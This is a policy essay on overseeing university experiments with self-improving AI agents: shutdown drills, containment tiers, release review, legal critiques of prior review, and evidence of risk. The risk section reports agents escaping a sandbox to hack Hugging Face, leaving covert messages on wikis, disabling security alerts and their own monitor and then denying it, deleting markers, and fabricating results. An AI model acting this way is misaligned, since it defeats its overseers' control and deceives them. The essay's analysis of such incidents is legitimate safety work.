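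Ending a conversation with an agent may not stop it. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so the agent could start work again half an hour later. Whoever stops it has to shut down the machine or cancel its scheduled tasks and revoke its credentials.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to test in advance whether agents can be shut down. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it is doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. If several agents normally work together, the drill must include all of them. A university group could do this in an afternoon. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, NIST and its partner agencies also want operators to shut an agent down when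 its monitoring fails or somebody tampers with it, and to check the monitoring and the off switch before restarting.

The group then has to decide which version to restart, a step where self-improving agents differ most from other software. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when conditions change after a version has passed its tests. They had language models rewrite small programs, which initially checked for permission before every protected action, to run more efficiently.

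One typical rewrite saved the result of a permission check and reused it until the program's local access token changed. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission further up the system without affecting the token. The rewritten program then kept acting without permission, while the slower original still behaved correctly.

The team repeated the experiment with existing software for running archives of agents, including parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, the software kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old test scores, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the team updated the scores with new tests, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that failed those tests. However, five runs ended with programs that failed a separate set of tests, three of them by acting without permission.

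Detecting the fault did not always remove it either. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, a rule that kept the current program when no replacement passed left the unsafe program in use, while going back to the original program restored safety.

The researchers changed the permissions on purpose, and all 22 unsafe runs used the same model, so the figures don't show how often a real laboratory would have this problem. They do support two additions to the rule. The group should repeat its safety tests whenever the agent's permissions or surroundings change, and it should decide beforehand what will run if every new version fails. The original program is a sensible fallback if it passes the current tests. Otherwise, the run should pause. In the main experiments, careful testing with a safe fallback still cut running costs by more than 43%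 on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

For incident reporting, the last item on the list, NIST and its partners define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its markers had instructions to leave them alone, so its group would have had a control incident or a near miss to report.

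However, the agencies count an action as instructed if a hostile outsider tricked the agent into it. That excludes many of the failures in Shapira and colleagues' study, where the researchers played the hostile outsiders. The distinction may help someone investigating why an agent misbehaved, but it makes little difference to a person whose data the agent has disclosed. A university should require a report in either case and notify any affected people outside the university.

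### Three experiments by tier

A single set of precautions would be too strict for some projects and too lax for others. The table sorts three illustrative experiments into tiers by what the agent can access. The experiments only broadly resemble real ones.

| Experiment | What the agent can reach | Tier | Before the first run | During the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent edits its scaffold in an offline container and uses an open-weight model on the group's own processors, as in the Mendel Gödel Machine | Its container and the local model | 1 | The group registers and starts at once | The group follows the standing rules, and the security office visits a sample of groups |
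| A similar agent uses commercial models over the internet, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The model companies' servers | 2 | Someone outside the group checks that the gateway blocks every other connection | The gateway records all traffic, and the group repeats its safety tests after any change in access |
| Agents have email, chat, a shell and instructions that they can edit, as in *Agents of Chaos* | Members of the public and outside services | 3 | The security office approves the set-up after a stop drill and a short trial | Someone is always on call, and a person reviews outgoing messages every day |

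Biosafety also uses numbered containment levels, but its committees have to rank the organism as well. For agents, the security office can mostly assign a tier from a list of the agent's connections. It could require a safer set-up for the third experiment, but it would not decide whether the research was worth doing. Many of the projects in Chen and colleagues' survey would need only a registration form, and those that only redraft an answer would need no form.

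A group that wants to give its agent more access would first have to meet the requirements of the higher tier. This would provide the fresh review that Liu and colleagues asked for and make clear who has to do it.

Reach is an imperfect guide to risk, though. CyberEvolver, the hacking agent that revises its own scaffold, would fall into tier 1 if it ran offline, yet an agent learning to find weaknesses in software is the kind most likely to find one in its container. A university could therefore require an outside inspection of any agent that learns to attack computers, even if it has no network connection.

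Two recent documents support that stricter treatment. In October 2026, an international group of scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for strong containment of models with hacking skills, such as disconnecting them from the internet, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which researchers have weakened a model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, and not to rely solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

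### Publication and release

The main objection to these rules is that they apply only while the agent is running in the laboratory. A group could follow every one of them and then put its most capable agent on a public website.

Liu and colleagues released the Mendel Gödel Machine's code for research on sandboxed agents. They discouraged unrestricted use of the evolved scaffolds elsewhere, but they have no practical way to prevent it. They acknowledge that the same methods could help someone write malicious software or exploit vulnerable systems.

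Their results also suggest that a released scaffold can be more capable than the agent the group ran. They moved a scaffold that had evolved with the small Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without evolving it further. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek scored 45% with the original scaffold and 75% with the evolved one. In a separate test, a scaffold evolved on Polyglot scored almost 97% on the full set of exercises with the same DeepSeek model. A stranger could likewise combine a published scaffold with a model that did not exist when the university inspected the sandbox.

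Supporters of safety rules can reply that chemical safety rules have the same limit and are still useful. A safety officer checks how a chemist stores a poison but doesn't decide whether she may publish a way to make it. The company agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, so controls on running agents address a kind of harm that has already happened.

The rule could also require a short review before release. The responsible person would list the versions the group wants to publish, test them with the strongest model the group can readily obtain, and record the reasons for releasing or withholding each one. The university would know which groups to ask because they would already have registered.

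This is probably enough for a general coding agent, which adds little to what companies already sell. It is less clearly enough for an agent that has learned to attack computers, because publication could do more harm than the run. Somebody would have to weigh that harm against the value of open research, and skill in inspecting network settings does not qualify a person to do that.

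## The case against prior review

Critics of prior review would say that nobody should have the power to weigh a study's dangers against its value and then forbid it. Some think it is wrong in principle to make scholars ask permission. Others think review does more harm than it prevents, and others expect officials to use it for political ends. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others. Nearly all the critics were writing about research on people, so only some of their premises hold for a program that edits its own code.

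### Approval as a licence

The law professor Philip Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, compares IRBs with the press licensors of seventeenth-century England. The Star Chamber, a royal court, made people get permission before printing anything, and had judges, bishops and university officials read the manuscripts. They usually approved them, sometimes after cutting or changing the text. Hamburger thinks the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press from the US government, forbids IRBs for the same reason that it forbids press licensing:

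1. The First Amendment absolutely bars laws that make people get permission to speak or print words.
2. The federal rules on IRBs make researchers get permission.
3. Those rules target speech, because much research on people consists of asking questions, taking notes and publishing the answers.
4. The government imposes the rules through conditions on research money and through universities' fear of lawsuits, and it may not use such conditions to obtain a system of licensing.
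5. The risk to research subjects does not justify licensing, since there are other ways to prevent harm.
6. Licensing seriously harms researchers and what they can say.

The claim that the ban is absolute goes further than current law. The Supreme Court forbids the government from licensing speech unless it has a strong enough reason, and Hamburger criticises the Court for allowing that exception. No court is known to have struck down the Common Rule on his grounds.

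A university committee modelled on biosafety review would also be a licensing system, since a group would have to wait for its permission. Whether it would be licensing speech is less clear. Hamburger accepts that governments may license conduct and products, such as new drugs, and running an agent that can reach other people's computers looks like conduct. But the agent's scaffold is text, and he would protect words and numbers even in private notes. On his view, a group should be free to write a self-improving agent but might need permission to run it.

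The Common Rule applies to work that aims at generalizable knowledge, so a scholar may need approval for an interview that a salesman could conduct freely. The sample NSF grant condition avoids this problem because it depends on what the software does, whether or not anyone plans to publish. Hamburger's objection would apply much more strongly to a compulsory review before a group releases its code, because that would restrict publication directly.

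### The costs of borrowed rules

The historian Zachary Schrag argues that American regulators extended rules written for medicine to the social sciences. His book *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) draws on unpublished documents and on interviews with people who helped write the policies, according to Jessee (2011). Hammersley (2023) makes a similar complaint about Britain in *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight*.

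Schrag (2011), in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, notes that governments began requiring review after doctors had seriously harmed patients, as in the Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated. He finds no comparable record of abuse in the social sciences. The anthropologist who handled human-subjects issues at NSF from 1993 to 2006 never learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research. Yet one committee wanted written consent from about 250 employees of a games company and from the baristas who served the researcher coffee. Another blocked interviews with failed suicide bombers that might have helped prevent attacks.

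Like interview research, university experiments with self-improving agents have no record of abuse comparable to the Tuskegee syphilis study. But the field is only a few years old, so its record is weaker evidence against prior review than the decades-long record of interview research.

Schrag's worry about borrowed rules carries over better, because biosafety rules only partly fit software. His point about timing applies even more strongly. Ethnographers often don't know at the start what they will ask, so a committee reviews a plan that the fieldwork will change. Similarly, a committee reviewing a self-improvement experiment would review an agent that the run will replace. Schrag cites a proposal for committees to ask four open questions, and the one about what happens if the project changes focus after approval would be a good question for these experiments too.

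The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) warned in 1981 that IRBs could seriously threaten academic freedom, according to Academe Blog's *New AAUP Report on IRB Rules* (2012). In 2006 it recommended exempting surveys, interviews and observation in public places when the subjects are autonomous adults. AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013) adds two arguments that apply directly to agents:

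- Governments that respect liberty normally list what they forbid and allow everything else. The Common Rule covers human-subjects research in general and lists the exceptions. A rule for agents could list the few set-ups that need approval and leave other experiments alone.
- A study can harm people through its method or through careless storage of their data. The AAUP saw no reason to think that IRB members were especially good at judging data storage. Judging a sandbox is a similar technical task, which favours standing rules and a security office over a general committee.

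The AAUP also read 28 responses to a federal proposal for reform, mostly from scholarly associations. Some respondents objected to needing approval before any change in procedure. Applied literally, that requirement would be unworkable for a self-improving agent. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule has since addressed some of the critics' complaints, for example by excluding oral history and journalism.

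*Problems with Minimal-Risk Research Oversight*, a reply to the AAUP's 2006 report, argues that the AAUP had not shown that IRBs threaten academic freedom, and that its preferred alternative, review by departments, would create threats of its own. The second point is a fair warning for a small computer science department, where the only people qualified to review an agent may be its builder's rivals or friends.

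The Illinois White Paper, which scholars at the University of Illinois published in 2005, described "mission creep", in which IRBs take on more and more work and concentrate on paperwork at the expense of difficult ethical questions. It argued that fear of missing the one bad case in a thousand leads IRBs to over-document the other 999, which leaves less time for the riskiest studies. This argument does not depend on premises about speech or medicine, so it applies fully to a committee faced with hundreds of routine agent projects.

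Whether prior review is worth its cost depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how often reviewers would prevent it. Suppose that review costs $2,000 per project in staff time and delay, that one project in a thousand would otherwise cause serious harm, and that reviewers would prevent half of those cases. Review pays for itself only if the average harm exceeds $4 million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for self-improving agents. But the same calculation can justify reviewing a hacking agent with a network connection and exempting an offline agent that solves programming exercises.

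The evidence on IRBs is inconclusive. According to Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, the law professor Carl Schneider points out in *The Censor's Hand* that regulators have produced no direct evidence that IRBs prevented harm. However, prevented harm leaves little trace. Schrag cites a survey in which only 8% of ethnographers thought their committee's changes would protect the people they studied, while 32% thought the changes would hurt them. But these researchers were judging their own reviewers, and many of Schrag's other examples are stories he collected because something had gone wrong.

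Tapscott (2025), in *“Beneficence” and Its Discontents*, doubts that reform can fix ethics review in the social sciences, because those disciplines have no shared account of what ultimately counts as benefit or harm. The objection is stronger against a committee that judges whether faster AI progress is good for the world than against one that checks containment, since almost everyone agrees that breaking into a stranger's server is harmful.

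### What US law allows

The First Amendment limits governments, so a private university such as Stanford can require approval for its own grants without raising a constitutional question, unless the government made it do so. The First Amendment does apply to a public university's rules, because the university is part of the state.

In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court described academic freedom as a special concern of the First Amendment, but it has never settled whether that freedom belongs to professors or to their universities. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia law that made state employees, including professors, get approval before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers, even for research. The court held that any constitutional right to academic freedom belonged to the university. That decision binds courts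 in only one region, but it suggests that a professor at a public university might struggle to challenge a rule about what may run on the university's machines.

Courts have also treated computer code as speech, within limits. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed a restriction aimed at what the program did when it ran.

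Hamburger quotes the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the usual one for rules on conduct that also limit expression. The government must have the power to make the rule. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict expression no more than that interest requires. A rule that an agent must run in a sandbox would probably pass, because it aims to prevent break-ins and leaves the group free to write and publish. A rule requiring approval for all "research on self-improvement" would probably fail, because it would also cover purely theoretical work.

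Supporters of review often note that biosafety and animal committees have approved experiments for decades without ending academic freedom. This is a good reply to the claim that all prior approval is censorship. Most of what these committees control, such as how a laboratory handles a virus, is conduct rather than speech, even by Hamburger's standards. Their survival is weaker evidence that their benefits outweigh their burdens, because IRBs, whose value critics dispute, have survived too.

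Another common reply is that no one is owed a grant. Hamburger quotes a 2001 AAUP report, which was more sympathetic to IRBs than the AAUP's later reports and argued that a condition on federal research money doesn't violate academic freedom if it violates no right. He answers that choosing which projects deserve money is different from making universities license research that the government doesn't fund.

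Two Supreme Court decisions set the main limits on funding conditions that restrict speech. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) upheld a rule that federally funded family-planning projects could not counsel patients about abortion. The government could choose what its programme paid for, and clinics could still offer such counselling through a separate project with other money. The Court added that the government has less freedom to use funding to control speech at universities. In the 2013 *Alliance for Open Society* case, the Court struck down a condition that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it reached beyond the funded programme and required the groups to adopt a belief.

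These cases suggest how courts might treat different conditions on agent research, although no court has considered one:

| Condition | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| A funded group must isolate its agent and keep logs | Probably lawful, because it governs conduct within the funded project |
| The university must isolate all such agents, whoever pays | Less certain, but the biosafety rules for recombinant DNA already work this way |
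| A funded group needs federal permission to publish its code | Doubtful, because it licenses publication |
| The university must declare that self-improving AI should be banned | Probably unlawful under the 2013 decision |

### The funding disputes of 2025 and 2026

The fear that officials would misuse a power over research became much less hypothetical in 2025. The Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected demands about how it was run. In one letter, the government accused Harvard of failing to meet "intellectual and civil rights conditions", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration's Freeze Of Grants To Harvard University*. Columbia, facing similar pressure, changed its policies and agreed to pay $220 million to get its research money back, according to TRT World's *Judge rules Trump unlawfully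 cancelled Harvard's $2.2B research grants*.

The main legal objection in the US is based on the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine. As NPR's *Trump has sued universities for billions. Here's what the strategy tells us* (2026) explains, the government can't make people give up a constitutional right, such as free speech, in return for a benefit.

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 5 October 2026 it argued that the dispute was about contracts and that the judge had no power to make it pay, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*. Its lawyer told the court that "there's no First Amendment right to money", as The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*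 (2026) reports. No decision had been reported by late November. Supporters of safety conditions would be making a very similar argument if they said that no one is owed a grant.

Researchers at the University of California have won a broader ruling on free speech. Between January and July 2025 the administration cancelled more than $900 million of their grants, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026), and courts have since restored almost all of them. Agencies searched applications for words such as "diversity", and NSF's searches caught a project on how the diversity of leaves affects aquatic insects. NSF and other agencies later confirmed in court that they had cut grants presumed to express views the administration disliked, as Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports.

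In May 2026 an appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment. It distinguished declining to fund a programme from rejecting particular applicants for their views. On 16 November the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal, which concerned $59 million in grants, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place but doesn't make it binding nationwide.

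A separate ruling in July 2026 protects existing grants even if no one's views are at issue. Judge Indira Talwani held that agencies can't cancel an award because their priorities have changed, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*. She relied on the Constitution's spending clause as well as the grant regulations, so the White House can't remove the whole basis of her decision by rewriting the regulations. Manganis (2026) reports in *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* that a Massachusetts judge refused on 3 November to suspend what appears to be the same ruling.

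Officials have also tried to add conditions without clear authority from Congress. In September 2026 a judge rejected conditions on education research that the White House budget office had added in footnotes to spending documents, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). NSF would have a better basis for a safety clause, because Congress has told it to consider the ethical and safety risks of research.

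None of these cancellations involved a review committee. Officials used general powers over funding, so the cases are better evidence against vague powers than against review.

Still, prior approval would let officials block research in a way that the recent rulings might not prevent. Talwani's decision protects existing awards, so it would not help a researcher who was denied approval before receiving one. The California researchers won because the agencies had targeted viewpoints, but an official who blocked an agent project over poor containment would have a neutral reason, and the researcher would have to prove that it was an excuse. A university committee would be more independent of the White House than a federal one, but Columbia's settlement shows that universities can give in to financial pressure.

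### Alternatives to permission

Most critics of prior review accept that research can do harm but would deal with it by other means. Schrag suggests training in each discipline, and told IRB Advisor that scholarly associations already have codes of ethics and that universities have censured people who break them. Computer science has such codes too, but a student couldn't work out from a general duty to avoid harm whether her agent should have an email account, so training would have to cover sandboxes and credentials.

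Liability is another alternative to prior review. If an agent damaged a stranger's server, the owner could sue the university for negligence, so the university would have a reason to be careful even without prior review. But the owner would first have to trace the damage to the university. State universities also have some immunity from lawsuits, and a bad enough accident could cost more than any university can pay. Liability may also lead universities to require committee review anyway. The AAUP reports that fear of lawsuits is one reason most universities require IRB approval even for privately funded studies.

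Disclosure is easier to reconcile with Hamburger's argument, because a group that gives notice doesn't have to wait for an answer. The registration rule suggested for offline agents works this way. A plan on file also helps a university act later. A Johns Hopkins professor told his ethics committee that his team would not collect names in a study of deaths in Iraq. The survey forms turned out to have space for names, and the university suspended his right to lead studies on people. Schrag counts this as one of the review system's rare successes, but the university could have compared the forms with the plan even if nobody had needed to approve the plan first.

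Critics also prefer checks after the fact. A researcher quoted in Reason's *Academia's Unconstitutional Restraining Order* would consider it a big improvement if the government checked on him only after he had talked to people or read something. Such checks suit experiments like the Darwin Gödel Machine, since an auditor could read the saved edits and see what the agent did.

Schrag would move much ethics review to just before publication, when an outside reader could look for passages that might harm someone. An outside tester could likewise check an agent before its group released the code. But if the government required this test, it would resemble the old licensing of the press more closely than approving the experiment before it runs does. A group could still choose to ask a colleague to test its agent.

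Reviewing an experiment afterwards works best when someone can repair the damage. A university can punish a group that let its agent read private files, and it can restore a server from a backup, but it can't recover an agent that strangers have already copied. Objectors who rely on later review have to explain why that loss would be tolerable or too unlikely to justify prior review.

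## How much risk university experiments carry

People who disagree about the danger of these experiments often have different dangers in mind. An agent could do damage while it runs, for example by breaking into a stranger's server. The researchers could publish a method that somebody else uses to build a harmful agent. Or the work could contribute to runaway improvement, which I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. A secure sandbox reduces only the first of these dangers.

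### Damage during a run

No university's self-improving agent is publicly known to have damaged an outside system. The evidence for concern comes mostly from OpenAI, whose agents repeatedly reached outside systems in 2026 during tests and training. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice doesn't mean an agent broke in, and the known cases vary widely.

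The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, with certain safeguards switched off. An unreleased research model carried out much of the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software store that served the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

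Some of the trouble at OpenAI began with badly prepared tasks. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that some tasks were impossible without internet access, and that OpenAI's team had forgotten to upload a file for one of them. As early as May, agents left notes asking each other for help, then looked for a way to get online. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar breaches.

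Other cases arose outside hacking tests. In May, agents trying to fetch a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library sent seven probes for security flaws after ordinary requests failed, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Transluce, the research laboratory that discovered the probes, found no sign that they worked. The university also found no breach, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026). In June, a model that OpenAI was training to do medical research online got into non-public files on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. The site held no individual medical records. OpenAI did not tell the agency until 10 September.

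OpenAI had apparently allowed some agents to read the web but not to post anything. The agents got around this by leaving messages for one another on old wikis and other sites, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The sites reportedly included link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, at the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University. Reuters could not verify every claim and considered the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. Toronto confirmed only that OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity". At Vanderbilt, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log, Fortune (2026) reports.

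Toronto, Vanderbilt and New Mexico were all on the receiving end. OpenAI, not a university, ran the agents.

Two cases from October look more like a university experiment, because the agents were doing ordinary coding jobs inside OpenAI. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another, using GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Both cases resemble the 2025 episode in which the Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted its markers, which now looks less like a quirk of an older model.

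A university group using current models should therefore expect an agent to work around a restriction occasionally, even if nobody has asked it to hack anything. *Agents of Chaos* documents other kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the attack. A university could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake with impossible tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, bases each improvement on a task that the parent agent failed, so an impossible task would never leave the pool. A research group can provide an exit by letting the agent report that a task can't be done.

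The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often a university would have this trouble. OpenAI's agents left each other notes for months, and the worst attack involved a model that universities can't get and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off on purpose. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but it was judging its own product, and those guardrails don't cover a group that downloads an open-weight model. The reports also don't give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they provide no rate to apply to universities.

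The absence of university cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people are looking for them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. University groups rarely publish anything comparable. Even OpenAI was slow to notice some of its incidents. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which cites Fortune, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most from May or June, and the company typically identified or published them months later. A doctoral student checking logs alone might never notice a few odd requests to a stranger's website.

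### Misuse of a published method

There is much less evidence on the risks of publication. Nobody is known to have traced a harmful agent to a university paper on self-improvement, but people who write malicious software seldom reveal where they got their ideas.

One argument for low risk is that an attacker already has plenty of methods, so withholding one more university paper would probably not hold them back for long. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several besides the Darwin Gödel Machine. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms, and Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a public program that repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. AIDE², from the company Weco, rewrites the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the changes that score better.

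The methods also work unevenly. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 improve the scaffold for their own research agents, using logs of earlier failures. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' evolved scaffold greatly improved bug-fixing by a model that had not been used to evolve it. The difference may be that tests can show whether a bug fix works, but there is no such test for a research plan. Breaking into a computer also has a clear test of success, so these methods may work best on tasks like hacking. This strengthens the case for checking hacking agents before release.

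### The shadow evaluations

The most relevant question for runaway improvement is whether agents can do AI research well enough to replace human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

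They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other proposed a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in the OpenClaw framework for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for processors, its own virtual machine and open web access. It could delegate work to helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The papers' authors helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

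The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect falling accuracy, and when those failed it argued that nothing similar could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

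The team then repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways.

These runs also provide some evidence about damage. The agents had open internet access, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. One agent saved an access token in its code repository. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. This is encouraging, but a rare accident would probably not occur in so few runs.

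The study is limited as evidence about runaway improvement. It covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway improvement is imminent. The team disclosed this and released the reviews, but withheld the detailed logs for one paper because it was not yet public, so outsiders can only partly check the team's interpretation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, and it did not test GPT-6 Astra either.

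Before the results were known, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, yet the agents resolved all but one. People who know the field well can evidently underestimate these systems too.

Runaway improvement may not depend on open-ended research. The Darwin Gödel Machine only has to raise its benchmark score, so it never has to judge whether an idea is interesting. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind, such as speeding up the training of small models. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is raising a known score. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that the mid-2026 agents they tested could not replace a researcher, but weaker evidence that those agents could not speed up research.

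### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought this automation would amplify every other risk, or that progress would become too fast for people to understand and control.

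That figure is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and through contacts at MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. The interviewers sought out people who disagreed with one another, so the arguments they collected are more useful than the study's percentages.

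The participants were also discussing systems that could meaningfully contribute to the most advanced models. Someone could consider those systems extremely dangerous without objecting to a student's coding agent.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. Both groups have reasons to be biased, because companies need to impress investors and academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the possibility that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

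Participants were split on red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One problem is that a precise limit may miss the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. For example, scientists meeting in Beijing said in a 2024 statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Read literally, this might require someone to approve every edit, however harmless, in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

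Transparency was more popular. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures such as mandatory reporting, though in the results section only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. These statements are compatible because a participant can want both transparency and fixed limits.

Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. If they are right, published university methods could become more valuable to outsiders, including those who would misuse them.

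It is unclear how much computing power dangerous self-improvement would need. Participants raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 interviews, but some saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. If runaway improvement requires training one leading model after another, no university can afford to start it, although a company could scale up a university's idea. If better scaffolds are enough, $22,000 might pay for a serious attempt. The shadow evaluations don't show which is true, since the two main agents failed with money left over.

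### Findings that would change the estimates

One bad case could largely persuade people who doubt that agents will cause damage during a run, particularly if a university's agent attacked an outside system while using a commercial model with its normal safeguards on. Showing that the risk is low would take more data. If 300 similar, independent runs with network access produced no serious breach, the true rate would probably be below 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a serious breach. Someone outside each group would also have to record the agents' connections, because a breach might otherwise go unnoticed.

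Misuse of published methods would be easier to study. Testers could compare the hacking ability of a group's released agent with that of the same model in an ordinary commercial scaffold. A large gap would strengthen the case for reviewing releases. If there were no gap, or if the next model closed it within weeks, there would be little reason to withhold the code.

Some of the evidence about runaway improvement that Field and colleagues' participants wanted now partly exists. One said it would be meaningful if an AI system trained a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself. A-Evolve-Training partly met this test by tuning a model more than four times that size, but it did not train the model from scratch. Another participant wanted an AI system to propose a new approach to such tuning and show that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters, which is harder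 because the idea has to be new.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Repeated acceptances would be a strong reason for concern, especially if the work was done within a university's budget, while repeated rejections of papers by stronger models would support the sceptics. It would also help to know whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so it may have judged them correctly or it may reject everything. A reviewer that could reliably tell good work from bad would give self-improving agents a score to optimise in open-ended research, where they now have none.

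## Whether university committees can judge AI risk

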